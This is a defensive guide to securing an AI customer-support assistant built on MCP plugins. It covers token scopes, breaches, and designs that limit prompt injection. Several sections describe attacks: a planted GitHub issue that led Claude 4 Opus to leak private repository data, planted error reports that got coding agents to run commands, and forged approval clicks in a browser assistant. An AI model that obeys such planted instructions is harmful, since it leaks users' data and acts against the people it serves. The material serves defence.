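The company can connect the customer database in two common ways. It can create a single service account that the assistant uses for every employee's look-ups, or it can have each employee consent separately, so that the plugin uses that employee's own token.

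A service account is simpler to run because it has only one credential to replace and lets the assistant work overnight, when nobody is available to consent. But the account needs enough access for the most senior employee who uses it, so a trainee could use the assistant to get a record they aren't allowed to open directly, and the database log would list only the assistant as the user.

With per-user delegation, the database applies each employee's own limits and logs the employee's name. Disabling a departing employee's account should also end the assistant's access through it. However, forty employees with three plugins each would have 120 grants, and a thief who broke into a publisher's token store could take all forty employees' tokens at once.

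The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives an example of overly broad permission in which a calendar bot has access to everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. The two recommendations are compatible, because a token can name both the employee and the assistant. For the invented company, per-user delegation makes sense for tickets and customer records, where access should differ between employees. The support address belongs to the whole team, so a single send-only account is adequate, provided the host application records which employee requested each email.

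### What MCP requires and what it leaves open

An MCP server doesn't have to require a token, and many of the specification's strict rules apply only to servers that use its authorisation scheme.

| Matter | Status in the July 2026 specification |
|---|---|
| Asking callers for authorisation | Optional |
| Using the OAuth scheme, for remote servers that do ask | Recommended |
| Within that scheme: PKCE, a token on every request, the audience check, no token passthrough | Required |
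| Requesting only the necessary scopes; issuing short-lived tokens | Recommended |
| How the authorisation server works internally | Outside the specification |
| OAuth for local servers that use stdio | Advised against; they should take credentials from their environment |

A local server's "environment" is the set of values the operating system gives it at startup. These values often include a key stored in a configuration file, with no consent page or expiry date.

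MCP also does not define what the scopes mean. Two mail plugins may both offer a scope called `mail`, which allows sending in one and access to everything in the mailbox in the other. The NSA found that many implementations that require a login still do not distinguish between reading, creating, changing and deleting data, and that the protocol has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts.

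#### The changes of 28 July 2026

The Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) calls the July version the largest revision since the protocol's launch. The new version removes sessions, which lets a publisher spread requests across ordinary web servers but also affects access control. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, such as a shopping-cart number, and the host application sends it back as an ordinary tool argument.

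Somebody who guesses or copies another user's handle could reach that user's data if the server treats the handle as proof of identity. The maintainers forbid this and recommend tying the handle to the user named in the verified token. This matters particularly in a language-model application, because the model normally supplies tool arguments and could copy somebody else's handle from a ticket.

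The July version also starts to phase out dynamic client registration, in which a host application new to an authorisation server registers automatically and receives a client ID. This is convenient when thousands of applications may connect to thousands of plugins, but an attacker's program can register just as easily. The replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, which the Model Context Protocol added in November 2025. The host application's publisher puts a file on its own website with the application's name and permitted return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client ID. An impostor would have to control that website to change the file.

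A local return address does not reliably identify a program on the employee's own machine, because another local program can imitate it. The maintainers therefore recommend extra warnings when all of an application's return addresses are local. An operator with only one host application can instead register it by hand with each authorisation server, which is simpler.

Dynamic registration remains available for older servers. The project's new policy is to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months before removing them, so dynamic registration should last until at least July 2027. The name comparison in step 6 of the consent flow, also a July change, prevents an attacker who controls one authorisation server from getting a code that belongs to another. Servers do not yet have to include their names, but the maintainers expect to require this in a later version.

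### How many servers ask for a login

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 remote MCP servers on the public internet. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a login, 2,312 (29%) relied on fixed tokens or keys, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

The researchers used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 addresses with traces of MCP. A program then sent each address the protocol's opening handshake and kept those that returned a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the remaining servers and found one false match, so misidentification cannot account for much of the result. Repeating the study would require a different probe for servers that support only the July version, which has no handshake.

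The 40.55% includes open servers whether or not they expose private data, and some kinds of server, such as one that looks up public transport times, have little reason to require a login. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer-management system, which its owner had exposed by mistake. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

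The study does not estimate how common such cases are, and the search engines it used miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks. It also counts an abandoned demonstration the same as a server with thousands of users. The figure justifies checking whether a plugin requires a login, but it is a poor estimate of how many people are at risk.

A second measurement, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. The 380 include servers that use fixed tokens or keys. The comparable share in the Fudan data is about 70%, though the samples differ. More alarmingly, *Exposed by Design* also found 640 servers that together advertised 687 tools for running operating-system commands without a login. Even a server that holds only public data should require a login for such a tool, because the tool can give a stranger control of the machine.

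#### Faults in the servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, anyone could use dynamic registration to add an application with any return address. An attacker can register an application with their own return address and send an employee a link to the genuine login page. If the employee approves, the server sends the authorization code to the attacker's address. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the exchange and knows the secret.

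On 72 servers, the consent page did not show the return address that might have warned the employee. Eighty-one servers accepted requests with PKCE missing or weakened, so a thief who intercepted an authorization code might be able to exchange it for an access token.

These 119 servers are not a representative sample of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers selected only servers that advertised dynamic registration, because they could not automate tests of the others, and then excluded most of those for reasons such as duplicate addresses, failed connections and company access controls. The registration result is therefore weak evidence about servers where somebody approves each application by hand. The researchers did confirm every flaw manually, without taking over real users' accounts, and obtained nine entries in the public vulnerability catalogue.

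### The Vercel and Context AI breach

A login that works as designed can still grant too much access. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed a breach that began with an AI tool one of its employees used. The tool relied on the same kind of OAuth grant that MCP uses, though neither Vercel nor the tool's maker mentions MCP in its account of the breach.

The tool was AI Office Suite, a consumer product that Context AI released in June 2025. Its agents helped users write presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could act in users' other applications through a third company's service. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but its settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions in its Google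 Workspace, Google's suite of business mail and documents.

In March 2026 Context AI discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and its consumer product. It learned only on 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel and investigating further, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Closing the environment could not by itself cancel tokens for Google accounts, because Google decides whether they are valid.

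The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into one of Vercel's internal environments. Neither company explains how the intruder used the Google account to get into the Vercel account.

Inside Vercel, the intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. These often include passwords and keys for databases and other services. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back. The intruder obtained variables without that mark, and Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately. It warned that deleting a project was not enough, because a stolen key could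 still give access to the system it was for.

Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more affected accounts after searching its logs more widely. It also found a few compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. Vercel, GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies confirmed that the intruder had not tampered with Vercel's published software packages. Vercel published the identifier of the tool's Google application so that other administrators could search for it, and warned that the wider compromise might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. It declared the incident closed on 16 October.

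An audience check would not have stopped this attack, because the intruder used the token at the service it was meant for. A narrower grant would probably have limited the attack, since a token for a few documents should not open an entire account. The most dependable protection would have been an administrator's rule blocking unapproved applications, which works even when a hurried employee clicks "Allow All". The invented company applies this rule to its mail, documents and customer database, and revokes old grants that are not in its plugin inventory.

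### How a confused deputy gets past the checks

In a confused deputy attack, a trusted program uses its own token on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen token like the one the intruder at Vercel had. In the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, the attacker compromises a minor tool, and the purchasing agent then takes every action in the finance system without the attacker ever logging in.

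Suppose the minor tool looks up delivery dates, and the attacker makes it return a date followed by an instruction to approve a €48,000 invoice. The agent sends the approval to the payment system with its own token. The payment system confirms that the token is genuine, has not expired, names the payment system as its audience and permits approvals. The request does not show that it came from the delivery-date tool, which has no right to approve anything.

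The organisation in the agencies' scenario also evaluated the purchasing agent's permissions only once, when it first deployed the agent. Other agents came to rely on its output without checking it, so a false approval could spread.

The simplest remedy is to let the agent prepare payments but not approve them. The payment system would then refuse any approval request from the agent, however persuasive the attacker's instruction. Another remedy is to send the user's identity with each request, so that the payment system can apply that user's limits. This protects against a junior buyer who tries to use the agent's greater powers. It fails if a finance manager with approval rights asks about the delivery, because the attacker's instruction would then run with the manager's authority. The agencies therefore also recommend that a person approve high-impact actions.

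A version of the same attack can occur during login, at MCP servers that connect many host applications to another company's service under one client ID. After an employee first approves access, that company may leave a cookie in the browser and skip the consent page next time. The attacker registers a new application with the MCP server and sends the employee a link. If the employee opens it while the browser still has the cookie, no consent page appears and the attacker receives the authorization code. The Model Context Protocol project requires these servers to ask the employee for consent for each application before forwarding them to the other company.

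### Permissions for the support assistant

The company starts by listing what the assistant must do to answer a ticket. The assistant has to read the ticket, look up one customer, consult a procedure, perhaps check a parcel's progress, and send one email. It never needs to delete anything. The table compares these needs with the access the plugins had when they were first connected.

| Plugin | Before | After | How the company enforces the new limit |
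|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Read, edit and delete all tickets | Read tickets in the employee's own queue | The employee's token, with a read-only scope |
| Customer database | Read and change every record through one shared account | Read the name, address and orders of the customer on the open ticket | The employee's token; the host application fills in the customer number |
| Knowledge base | Read and edit all company documents | Read support procedures | A service account with access to one folder |
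| Mail sender | Read, send and delete mail in the support mailbox | Send to the customer on the open ticket, after an employee's approval | A send-only scope; the host application checks the recipient and asks the employee |
| Web fetcher | Any address, including the company's internal network | Tracking pages of three parcel carriers | A filtering proxy for outgoing traffic; no token |

The limits in the "after" column require more than scopes. A scope can distinguish reading from writing, but it can rarely restrict access to "the customer on the open ticket". The host application must apply that limit by taking the customer number from the customer's login to the support site and ignoring any number the model supplies. If a ticket arrives by ordinary email, where senders can forge their addresses, an employee confirms the customer's identity first.

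The web fetcher's proxy restricts outgoing connections to specific addresses and access methods, as the NSA advises. It also blocks the plugin from reaching internal systems that require no login because they were built for use inside the company.

### What tighter access costs

#### Prompts and broken tasks

When a call needs more access than its token permits, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server should return "403 Forbidden" with the missing scopes. The host application can then ask the user to authorise a new token, which is called step-up authorisation. If 1% of the support assistant's 20,000 daily calls required this, employees would see 200 consent pages a day in total and would soon approve them without reading. The MCP project warns that badly chosen scopes may require frequent user interaction, and advises servers to request everything an operation needs at once.

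Step-up authorisation also tends to give tokens more permissions over time. The maintainers advise the host application to request the earlier scopes along with the new ones so that other tasks continue to work. If an employee once lets the assistant delete a duplicate ticket, later tokens may therefore permit deletion too. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance instead recommends revoking extra rights as soon as the sub-task ends. For a rare and risky action, an operator can follow both recommendations by using a separate token that expires within minutes and has no refresh token.

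These limits will block some legitimate work. A customer may ask the company to send a receipt to an accountant whose address is not on the ticket, or a question about a gift may involve both the buyer's and the recipient's records. An overnight job may have to stop because nobody is available to approve a new scope. The six agencies recommend starting with little access and widening it in stages. The company can review refused calls every week, add access for recurring tasks and leave unusual ones to employees.

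#### Scopes that are too coarse

Operators can apply least privilege only as far as the vendor's permission options allow. The NSA cites GitHub's MCP server, which could obtain read and write access across a user's public and private repositories when a task needed only one repository. MCP's default can also make access too broad. If a server doesn't specify the scopes for a request, the host application should ask for every scope on the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain the minimum for basic use, but a careless publisher can list every scope.

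If the mail provider offered only full mailbox access, the company could create a separate address with an empty mailbox and use it only for the assistant's replies. The token would still permit reading and deleting, but the mailbox would contain little. The host application could also block the plugin's other tools. The model could then no longer call them, but the publisher, or anyone who stole the publisher's token, could still open the mailbox directly. If neither workaround is good enough, the company has to choose another vendor or do without the plugin.

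#### Checks at start-up and checks at every call

Applications often check permissions once, when they start, and reuse the answer. This is fast and lets them keep working during an outage of the permission system. But in a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, it also lets an attacker in. A support agent with a poorly vetted scheduling component relies on stored decisions and keeps calling account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

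MCP requires a token in every request, but a server can confirm that the token is valid and still apply an access decision it made on Monday to an employee who changed departments on Tuesday. MCP servers also commonly reuse a stored authorisation regardless of who is calling, according to research by Huang and colleagues that Zhou and colleagues cite. A reviewer can test for this by logging in as two employees with different rights and making the same request as each.

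The six agencies recommend a central service that decides on each request as it arrives. If each check took 20 milliseconds, the support assistant's 20,000 daily calls would be delayed by less than seven minutes in total. Reliability is a bigger concern than delay, because the assistant has to stop whenever the central service does. The company could store decisions about reading procedures for a minute, but check every customer look-up and all outgoing mail.

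Even a permission check at every call covers only whether the employee and the assistant may perform an action. Suppose a hidden instruction in a ticket leads the model to send the customer a false promise of a refund. The recipient and scope are both correct, so the call goes through once the employee approves it.

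## Limiting what outside content can make the application do

Even with the right permissions, the support assistant can leak data as well as make false promises. If a session includes a stranger's text, data the stranger shouldn't see, and a way to send text out, the stranger's text can lead the model to send that data out. A session here means a stretch of work in which the model keeps adding to one input. The host application decides when a session starts and ends, since MCP no longer has its own sessions.

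Willison (2025), a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", gave this combination its popular name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns that the publishers of individual plugins cannot protect a user who combines all three ingredients.

### Counting the paths

The security company Invariant Labs (2025) describes a way to find these combinations before an attacker does, which it calls toxic flow analysis. The analyst notes for each tool how far to trust the text it returns, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, then looks for dangerous sequences. For the support assistant, as first connected, the notes fit in a small table:

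| Untrusted sources | Private stores | Outbound channels |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Customer database | Mail sender |
| Web pages | Knowledge base | Web fetcher |

An attack path takes one entry from each column, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One runs from a ticket through the customer database to the web fetcher.

The web fetcher appears twice because downloading a page also sends data out. *Flowsh* (2026), a design for a safer command line for AI agents, notes that a request to an attacker's web server reveals the requested address to the attacker. If a model includes a customer's name in that address, the request discloses the name even if the page doesn't exist.

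The company has already restricted the fetcher to the tracking pages of three parcel carriers. This removes it as an outbound channel and leaves 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths. The fetcher is still an untrusted source, because a tracking page can contain text that a sender or driver typed.

All four remaining paths end at the mail sender. The company limits look-ups and recipients, so an attacker who goes through the customer database would mostly receive their own address. The knowledge base is more of a problem. An attacker who opens a ticket is the customer on that ticket, so the mail passes the recipient check, and it could contain an internal procedure, such as the refund amount below which nobody checks a claim.

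The count of paths is accurate only if the list of channels is complete. Willison notes that loading an image, or showing a link for someone to click, can also send data out. If the employee's screen loads images from any address in the model's answer, the assistant started with three outbound channels and 12 paths, and restricting the web fetcher still leaves 8. Counting paths shows which changes would close several at once, but it doesn't measure how likely an attack is.

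### The GitHub demonstration of 2025

A single plugin can contain a whole path. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers showed this in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server, which connects a model to the code-hosting site. Their demonstration account had several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pac-Man game. Anyone on GitHub could file an issue (a bug report or request) in the public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for a model.

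Acting as the account's owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The model read the planted issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

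The owner had given the assistant access to both public and private repositories, and the token permitted each call it made. No plugin was malicious and nobody stole a token. The system lacked a boundary between work on the public repository and work on the private ones. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub cannot fix this by patching its server, because the fault lies in how the whole agent system combines permitted calls.

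Under the proposed rule, once a session has used one repository, the host application refuses calls that name another. In the demonstration, this would have blocked the first attempt to read a private repository, regardless of the issue's text. A developer who wants to copy a fix between two projects has to start a second session, which seems a minor inconvenience.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. The company sells software that enforces rules of this kind. Its demonstration shows that the attack was possible but doesn't measure how often it would succeed, and it used Claude 4 Opus, which is several generations old.

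### Coding agents in 2026

Newer agents still have this problem. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports tests by Tenet Security, which specialises in securing AI agents. Tenet planted text in error reports sent to Sentry, a service that collects such reports from running applications and is built to accept them from the public. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix outstanding errors, the agent treated the planted text as Sentry's own advice and ran the commands in it with the developer's full rights.

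Tenet reported that the attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and confirmed that it worked against more than 100 real targets. The agents ran the commands even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose set-up would accept planted reports, though it's unclear how many let a coding agent read the reports.

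Here, no boundary prevented the agent from running programs in response to text from the public. The attacker didn't need the agent to read private data first, so an operator who checks only for Willison's combination would miss this case.

Code repositories have a similar weak point in `AGENTS.md`, a file in which developers write standing instructions for coding agents to obey. Anyone who can change the file can therefore instruct the agent, including the author of a software package that edits it during installation. An operator should treat a change to this file like a change to the code, and should not let an agent obey the copy in a stranger's repository.

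### How often hidden instructions succeed

Developers have made models much more resistant to familiar attacks. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates email, banking, Slack, a cloud drive and travel booking. About two of the 935 existing attacks with hidden instructions (0.2%) succeeded, with no defences beyond those built into the model.

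The same researchers had far more success when they planted false data instead of instructions. A defence based on randomisation reduced the success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. CaMeL, a design that tracks where data comes from and restricts where it may go, still let 23.1% of these attacks through. For the support assistant, false data might be a delivery note that says a parcel came back to the warehouse. The note could lead to a refund even though it contains no command for the model to resist.

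The benchmark's 0.2% and Tenet's 85% come from different kinds of test. The benchmark used instructions that were already in circulation, so developers could prepare their models for them. Tenet wrote new text to resemble the output of one particular tool, which developers use because they want to act on its output. An operator whose attackers will study the application should give more weight to tests like Tenet's, preferably repeated on the model the application uses.

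Attackers can also try repeatedly. In *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), attackers who adapted their text after each attempt succeeded more often as the number of attempts grew. The target was an unprotected agent built on a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing word by word, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary models. Repeated attempts still add up against ordinary models. If each hostile ticket had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 350 tickets would give the attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once, and a program can submit that many in an afternoon.

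#### Injection detectors

A detector is a second model or a filter that checks incoming text and blocks what looks like an attack. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% a failing grade in web security. If a detector missed 5% of hostile tickets at random, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors missed the GitHub attack.

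Detectors are still worth running, because they cost little and the company can learn from a burst of alarms that someone is attempting an attack. But the company should choose its other controls as if it had no detector.

### Separate sessions

The remaining defences assume that some hidden instructions will work, so they limit what happens next. They depend on source labels. When a piece of text arrives, the host application labels it with its source and the trust level the company has assigned to that source. The host application stores these labels outside the model's input, so the model cannot change them, and should copy them into the log.

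A label has no effect until a rule uses it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule that a small team can apply without new software. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

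An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. Property C is broader than Willison's outbound channel because it includes any change to a system, so the rule would have flagged the coding agents that Tenet attacked.

Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair to another within a session if the switch breaks the attack path. For example, an agent may start by browsing the web without access to private data, then lose all ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. The switch must be one-way because any hostile text from the web remains in the model's input.

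An assistant that writes from a company's real support address can do harm without knowing any secrets, because customers will rely on its promises. Meta says an attack on an agent without access to private data or sensitive systems has no meaningful impact, which is fair for the test environment it uses as an example.

The support assistant needs all three properties to answer a ticket, but the company can divide the work between two sessions. In the first, the model has only the ticket and no plugins. It fills in a form with an order number and one of a dozen categories, such as "late parcel" or "wrong item". The host application confirms that the order belongs to the customer who logged in. The second session, which never receives the ticket's text, looks up the order and the procedure and drafts the reply. A hidden instruction in the ticket can then do little more than make the model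 select the wrong category.

This works only if the form has no free-text fields. If the first session passes on a summary, the summary may repeat the attacker's instruction in different words. But without free text, the reply won't address anything that doesn't fit the form, including the customer's remark that this is the third late parcel in a month. An employee has to write or edit the reply to such tickets.

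### ACE: planning before reading

Two published designs go further and build the separation into the host application. ACE, which stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, makes the model commit to a plan before it reads anything from a plugin. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, describe three phases:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't know which plugins exist, so it invents the tools it would like to have, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text.

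2. A second model compares each invented tool with each installed plugin and decides, pair by pair, whether they match. Because it judges each pair separately, a plugin's description cannot talk the model out of using a competitor. Ordinary software then checks the finished plan against rules about which data may go to which plugin, and rejects a plan that, say, sends bank details to a mail plugin with clearance only for personal data.

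3. The host application runs the plan, with each plugin in its own container, a sealed environment with only the privileges it needs. Plugins cannot contact one another directly.

In ACE, a plugin's output can fill in a value in the plan but cannot add a step. In one test, a malicious ride-hailing plugin returned a sentence instructing the model to report a rival's fare as $85. IsolateGPT, an earlier design, passed the false fare to the user. ACE required the output to be a number, so it showed an error for the malicious plugin and the true fare for its rival. If the plugin had instead returned a plausible but false number for its own fare, ACE would presumably have shown it to the user.

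ACE blocked the attack in all 1,054 cases of InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden instructions in tool results. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the agent calls the attacker's tool, and no tool result can make ACE do that. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, ACE called an attacker's tool three times, each time because that tool suited the user's request.

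Usefulness varied more. In the team's 2026 tests, ACE called the expected InjecAgent tool without an error in 83.6% of cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. InjecAgent doesn't check whether the answer is right, because its simulated tools are so simple. In a harder test that did check, ACE with GPT-4o correctly answered 81% of questions about a small database with 17 tools, at an average of 16 seconds and $0.19 a question. At that price, 400 replies a day would cost the support team $76. These models are old, and current ones would probably write better plans.

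Some of the losses occur because the planner works without seeing the installed plugins' descriptions. When one user asked, "Find my future flight," the planner invented a tool for finding available flights, but the installed plugin searched existing bookings. The second model found no match, and the task failed. An ordinary agent would have read the plugin's description and interpreted the request correctly. The 2026 version lets the operator add a trusted description of the application's environment, which should help with cases like this.

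ACE also relies on users to label their data. If a user does not mark a source as sensitive, the check on the plan will not detect a leak from it.

### FIDES: rules about where information may flow

The second design, FIDES, lets the model plan as it goes but restricts its actions according to what it has read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built it at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

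When the model combines several pieces, FIDES combines their labels cautiously. The result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks two rules. A call with consequences can go ahead only if untrusted data had no influence on it. A call that sends data out can go ahead only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. The model can't override either check, so persuading it to make a forbidden call doesn't let the call through.

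#### What the reader lists do to a support reply

Applied strictly, the second rule would block much of the support assistant's ordinary work. Only the support staff and the customer may read the customer's record, and only the staff may read the procedure for late parcels. A reply that draws on both may go only to the staff, so the host application would refuse to send it to the customer.

The refusal is correct because this path would leak the refund threshold, but it also leaves customers without an answer. To answer them, the company has to split its procedures by hand into passages customers may see and passages they may not, and keep that split up to date.

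#### Hiding the text from the planner

The first rule is even stricter, because reading one ticket would make everything after it untrusted and block the mail. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the model that plans the work. The model receives only a name, such as `ticket_1`, which it can pass to other tools.

If the planner needs information about the ticket, it sends a question to a second, isolated model that has no tools. It also fixes the form of the answer, for example "yes" or "no", or one of four categories, and the software allows no other answer. Even an attacker who fully controls the isolated model can influence the planner only by choosing among the allowed answers. A choice among four categories carries two bits of information, too little for an instruction. The operator decides which forms of answer are narrow enough to count as safe.

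With appropriate rules, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Without the rules, attacks succeeded against every version the researchers tested, including FIDES, so hiding text is not enough on its own. When neither agent enforced rules, hiding text caused FIDES to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than a simple agent. When both enforced them, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. However, a simple agent under the same restrictions is easy to outperform, and these gains don't measure how much an operator gives up by moving from no restrictions to FIDES.

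Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES controls direct copying of data, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something from the sequence. If the assistant emails the fraud team only when a customer is on a watch list, anyone who sees that the email was sent can tell that the customer is on the list. Preventing such leaks completely would mean blocking almost any outgoing call after the agent has read private data.

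Unlike ACE, FIDES also treats tool definitions as trusted. A company that connects plugins from publishers it barely knows would get more protection from ACE, while FIDES suits one that has vetted its plugins and mainly worries about tickets and web pages. CaMeL's 23.1% is a reason for caution with both, since neither kind of design can verify that permitted data is true.

### Outbound filters

An operator who can't adopt either design can still inspect the data the application sends out. In August 2025, GitHub added a filter to its MCP server that checks tool calls on public repositories for credentials such as passwords and access tokens (GitHub, 2025). The filter can detect many credentials because they have a recognisable format. It would not have protected the owner's salary and travel plans in the GitHub demonstration in May, because these were written in ordinary sentences.

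Filters on the destination are more dependable than filters on the content. Meta suggests that a travel assistant should visit only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself. For parcel tracking, the support company can have the model name a carrier and the host application build the address from the tracking number in the order database, so that the model cannot put a customer's name in the address.

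The host application should not automatically load images in the model's answers, and it should show links in full. It can also strip attachments from the mail sender's drafts and reject any draft that copies a passage from an internal procedure word for word. A paraphrase would get through, so a person still has to read the drafts that drew on internal procedures.

### Human approval

Approval works best when the person can see what is wrong. An employee who sees only "Send email?" has no way to judge the email. The approval screen should show the recipient, the full text and the sources behind the draft, so that the employee can notice if a reply about a late parcel uses the internal refund procedure. The program should then send exactly the text the employee approved, and ask again if anything changes.

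The company can spare the hour or so a day needed to glance at every outgoing mail, but keeping employees attentive is harder. Suppose one mail in 10,000 were the result of an attack. Forty employees who each approve ten mails a day would together see one every 25 working days, and each employee would see one about every four years. By then most people will have stopped reading closely. Costa and colleagues warn of this fatigue and add that an attacker can also deceive the person who approves. For example, an employee could mistake a mail that promises a refund in friendly, correct English for good service.

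Product makers are reducing how often their programs ask for permission. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* notes that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, Claude Code runs many actions without asking. Fewer requests may improve safety if users give the remaining ones proper attention, but the operator should find out which actions the program no longer asks about.

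A click is also weak evidence that a person made a decision. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, failed to check whether a click that started one of its built-in tasks came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click and make the assistant read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high in severity, and critical for users who had turned on "Act without asking". Approval for important actions should therefore take place somewhere the agent and other extensions cannot reach, such as the payment system's own login page.

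The support company uses labels to decide how closely its employees check each draft reply. A draft based only on the customer's own order gets a quick look. If a draft drew on an internal procedure or on free text from a ticket, the employee has to open it and confirm the facts in the order system. If 5% of the 400 daily emails fell into this second group, the team would have 20 to check and could give each one two minutes in less total time than it now takes to skim all 400.

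### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use

The six agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks follows from the weaknesses of the models. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance notes that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of their language models, and gives the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. If nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore such an email, the safest course is to give the agent no access to sensitive data.

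In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommended that organisations start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges, and that they require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. Its 11 August notice for individuals recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (ASD, 2026).

The argument for wider use is that the newer defences don't need a model that resists every attack. A rule that limits a session to one repository, or mail to its permitted readers, holds even when an attacker completely controls the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) assumes that agents will have complex roles across business systems. It asks security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid credential doesn't establish which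 actions are authorised. OpenAI is right about credentials, though its optimism is unsurprising because it sells such agents.

The evidence favours the agencies' position for now, though less strongly than their wording suggests. ACE and FIDES were tested on simulated tools, against attacks that mostly predate them, and connecting plugins through MCP doesn't automatically provide either design. But a blanket limit to non-sensitive tasks would rule out nearly all customer support, including uses where a successful attack could do very little harm. It makes more sense to judge each task by the worst result an attacker could get with the controls in place.

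By that test, the support company can let the assistant answer questions about order status without approval. The model chooses a category, the host application fills a fixed template from the order database, and the worst an attacker can cause is an irrelevant message about the customer's own order. An employee must approve any free-text reply, and only employees make refunds and address changes, which they do in the order system. Even the status replies contain personal data, so the company is departing from the agencies' advice as written, and the support operations manager signs a note accepting that risk.

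## Approving and recording changes to plugins

The invented company approved its mail sender on 12 October 2026, after a reviewer read the tool definition and ran a trial. The approval applies to the plugin as it was that day. Six parts of the application can change independently afterwards, most without anyone at the company noticing.

| Part | Who can change it | How the operator can notice |
|---|---|---|
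| Code on the company's own machines | The plugin's publisher, through an update | A hash of the installed files |
| Tool definition | The publisher; for a remote plugin, at any moment | Comparison with a stored copy |
| Behaviour of a remote plugin | The publisher, or an intruder on its servers | Only from its effects |
| Permissions | An employee who approves a new scope; an administrator | The account provider's list of grants |
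| Standing instructions (the prompt) | The operator's own staff | The operator's own version control |
| Model | The model provider; the operator, when it switches | The model version named in each response |

Changes to the standing instructions and the model, the last two rows, need as much care as changes to the plugins. Somebody who shortens the standing instructions may delete the sentence that lets only employees issue refunds. A new model may treat an unchanged tool definition differently, such as by filling in an optional field that the old model left blank. Many providers offer both a fixed model version and a name that always points to the newest one. An operator that uses that name can get a new model without changing anything itself.

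### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. In 2025 a developer used npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, to publish `postmark-mcp`, a package that let an AI assistant send mail through Postmark. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the developer had copied a genuine project of the same name from GitHub.

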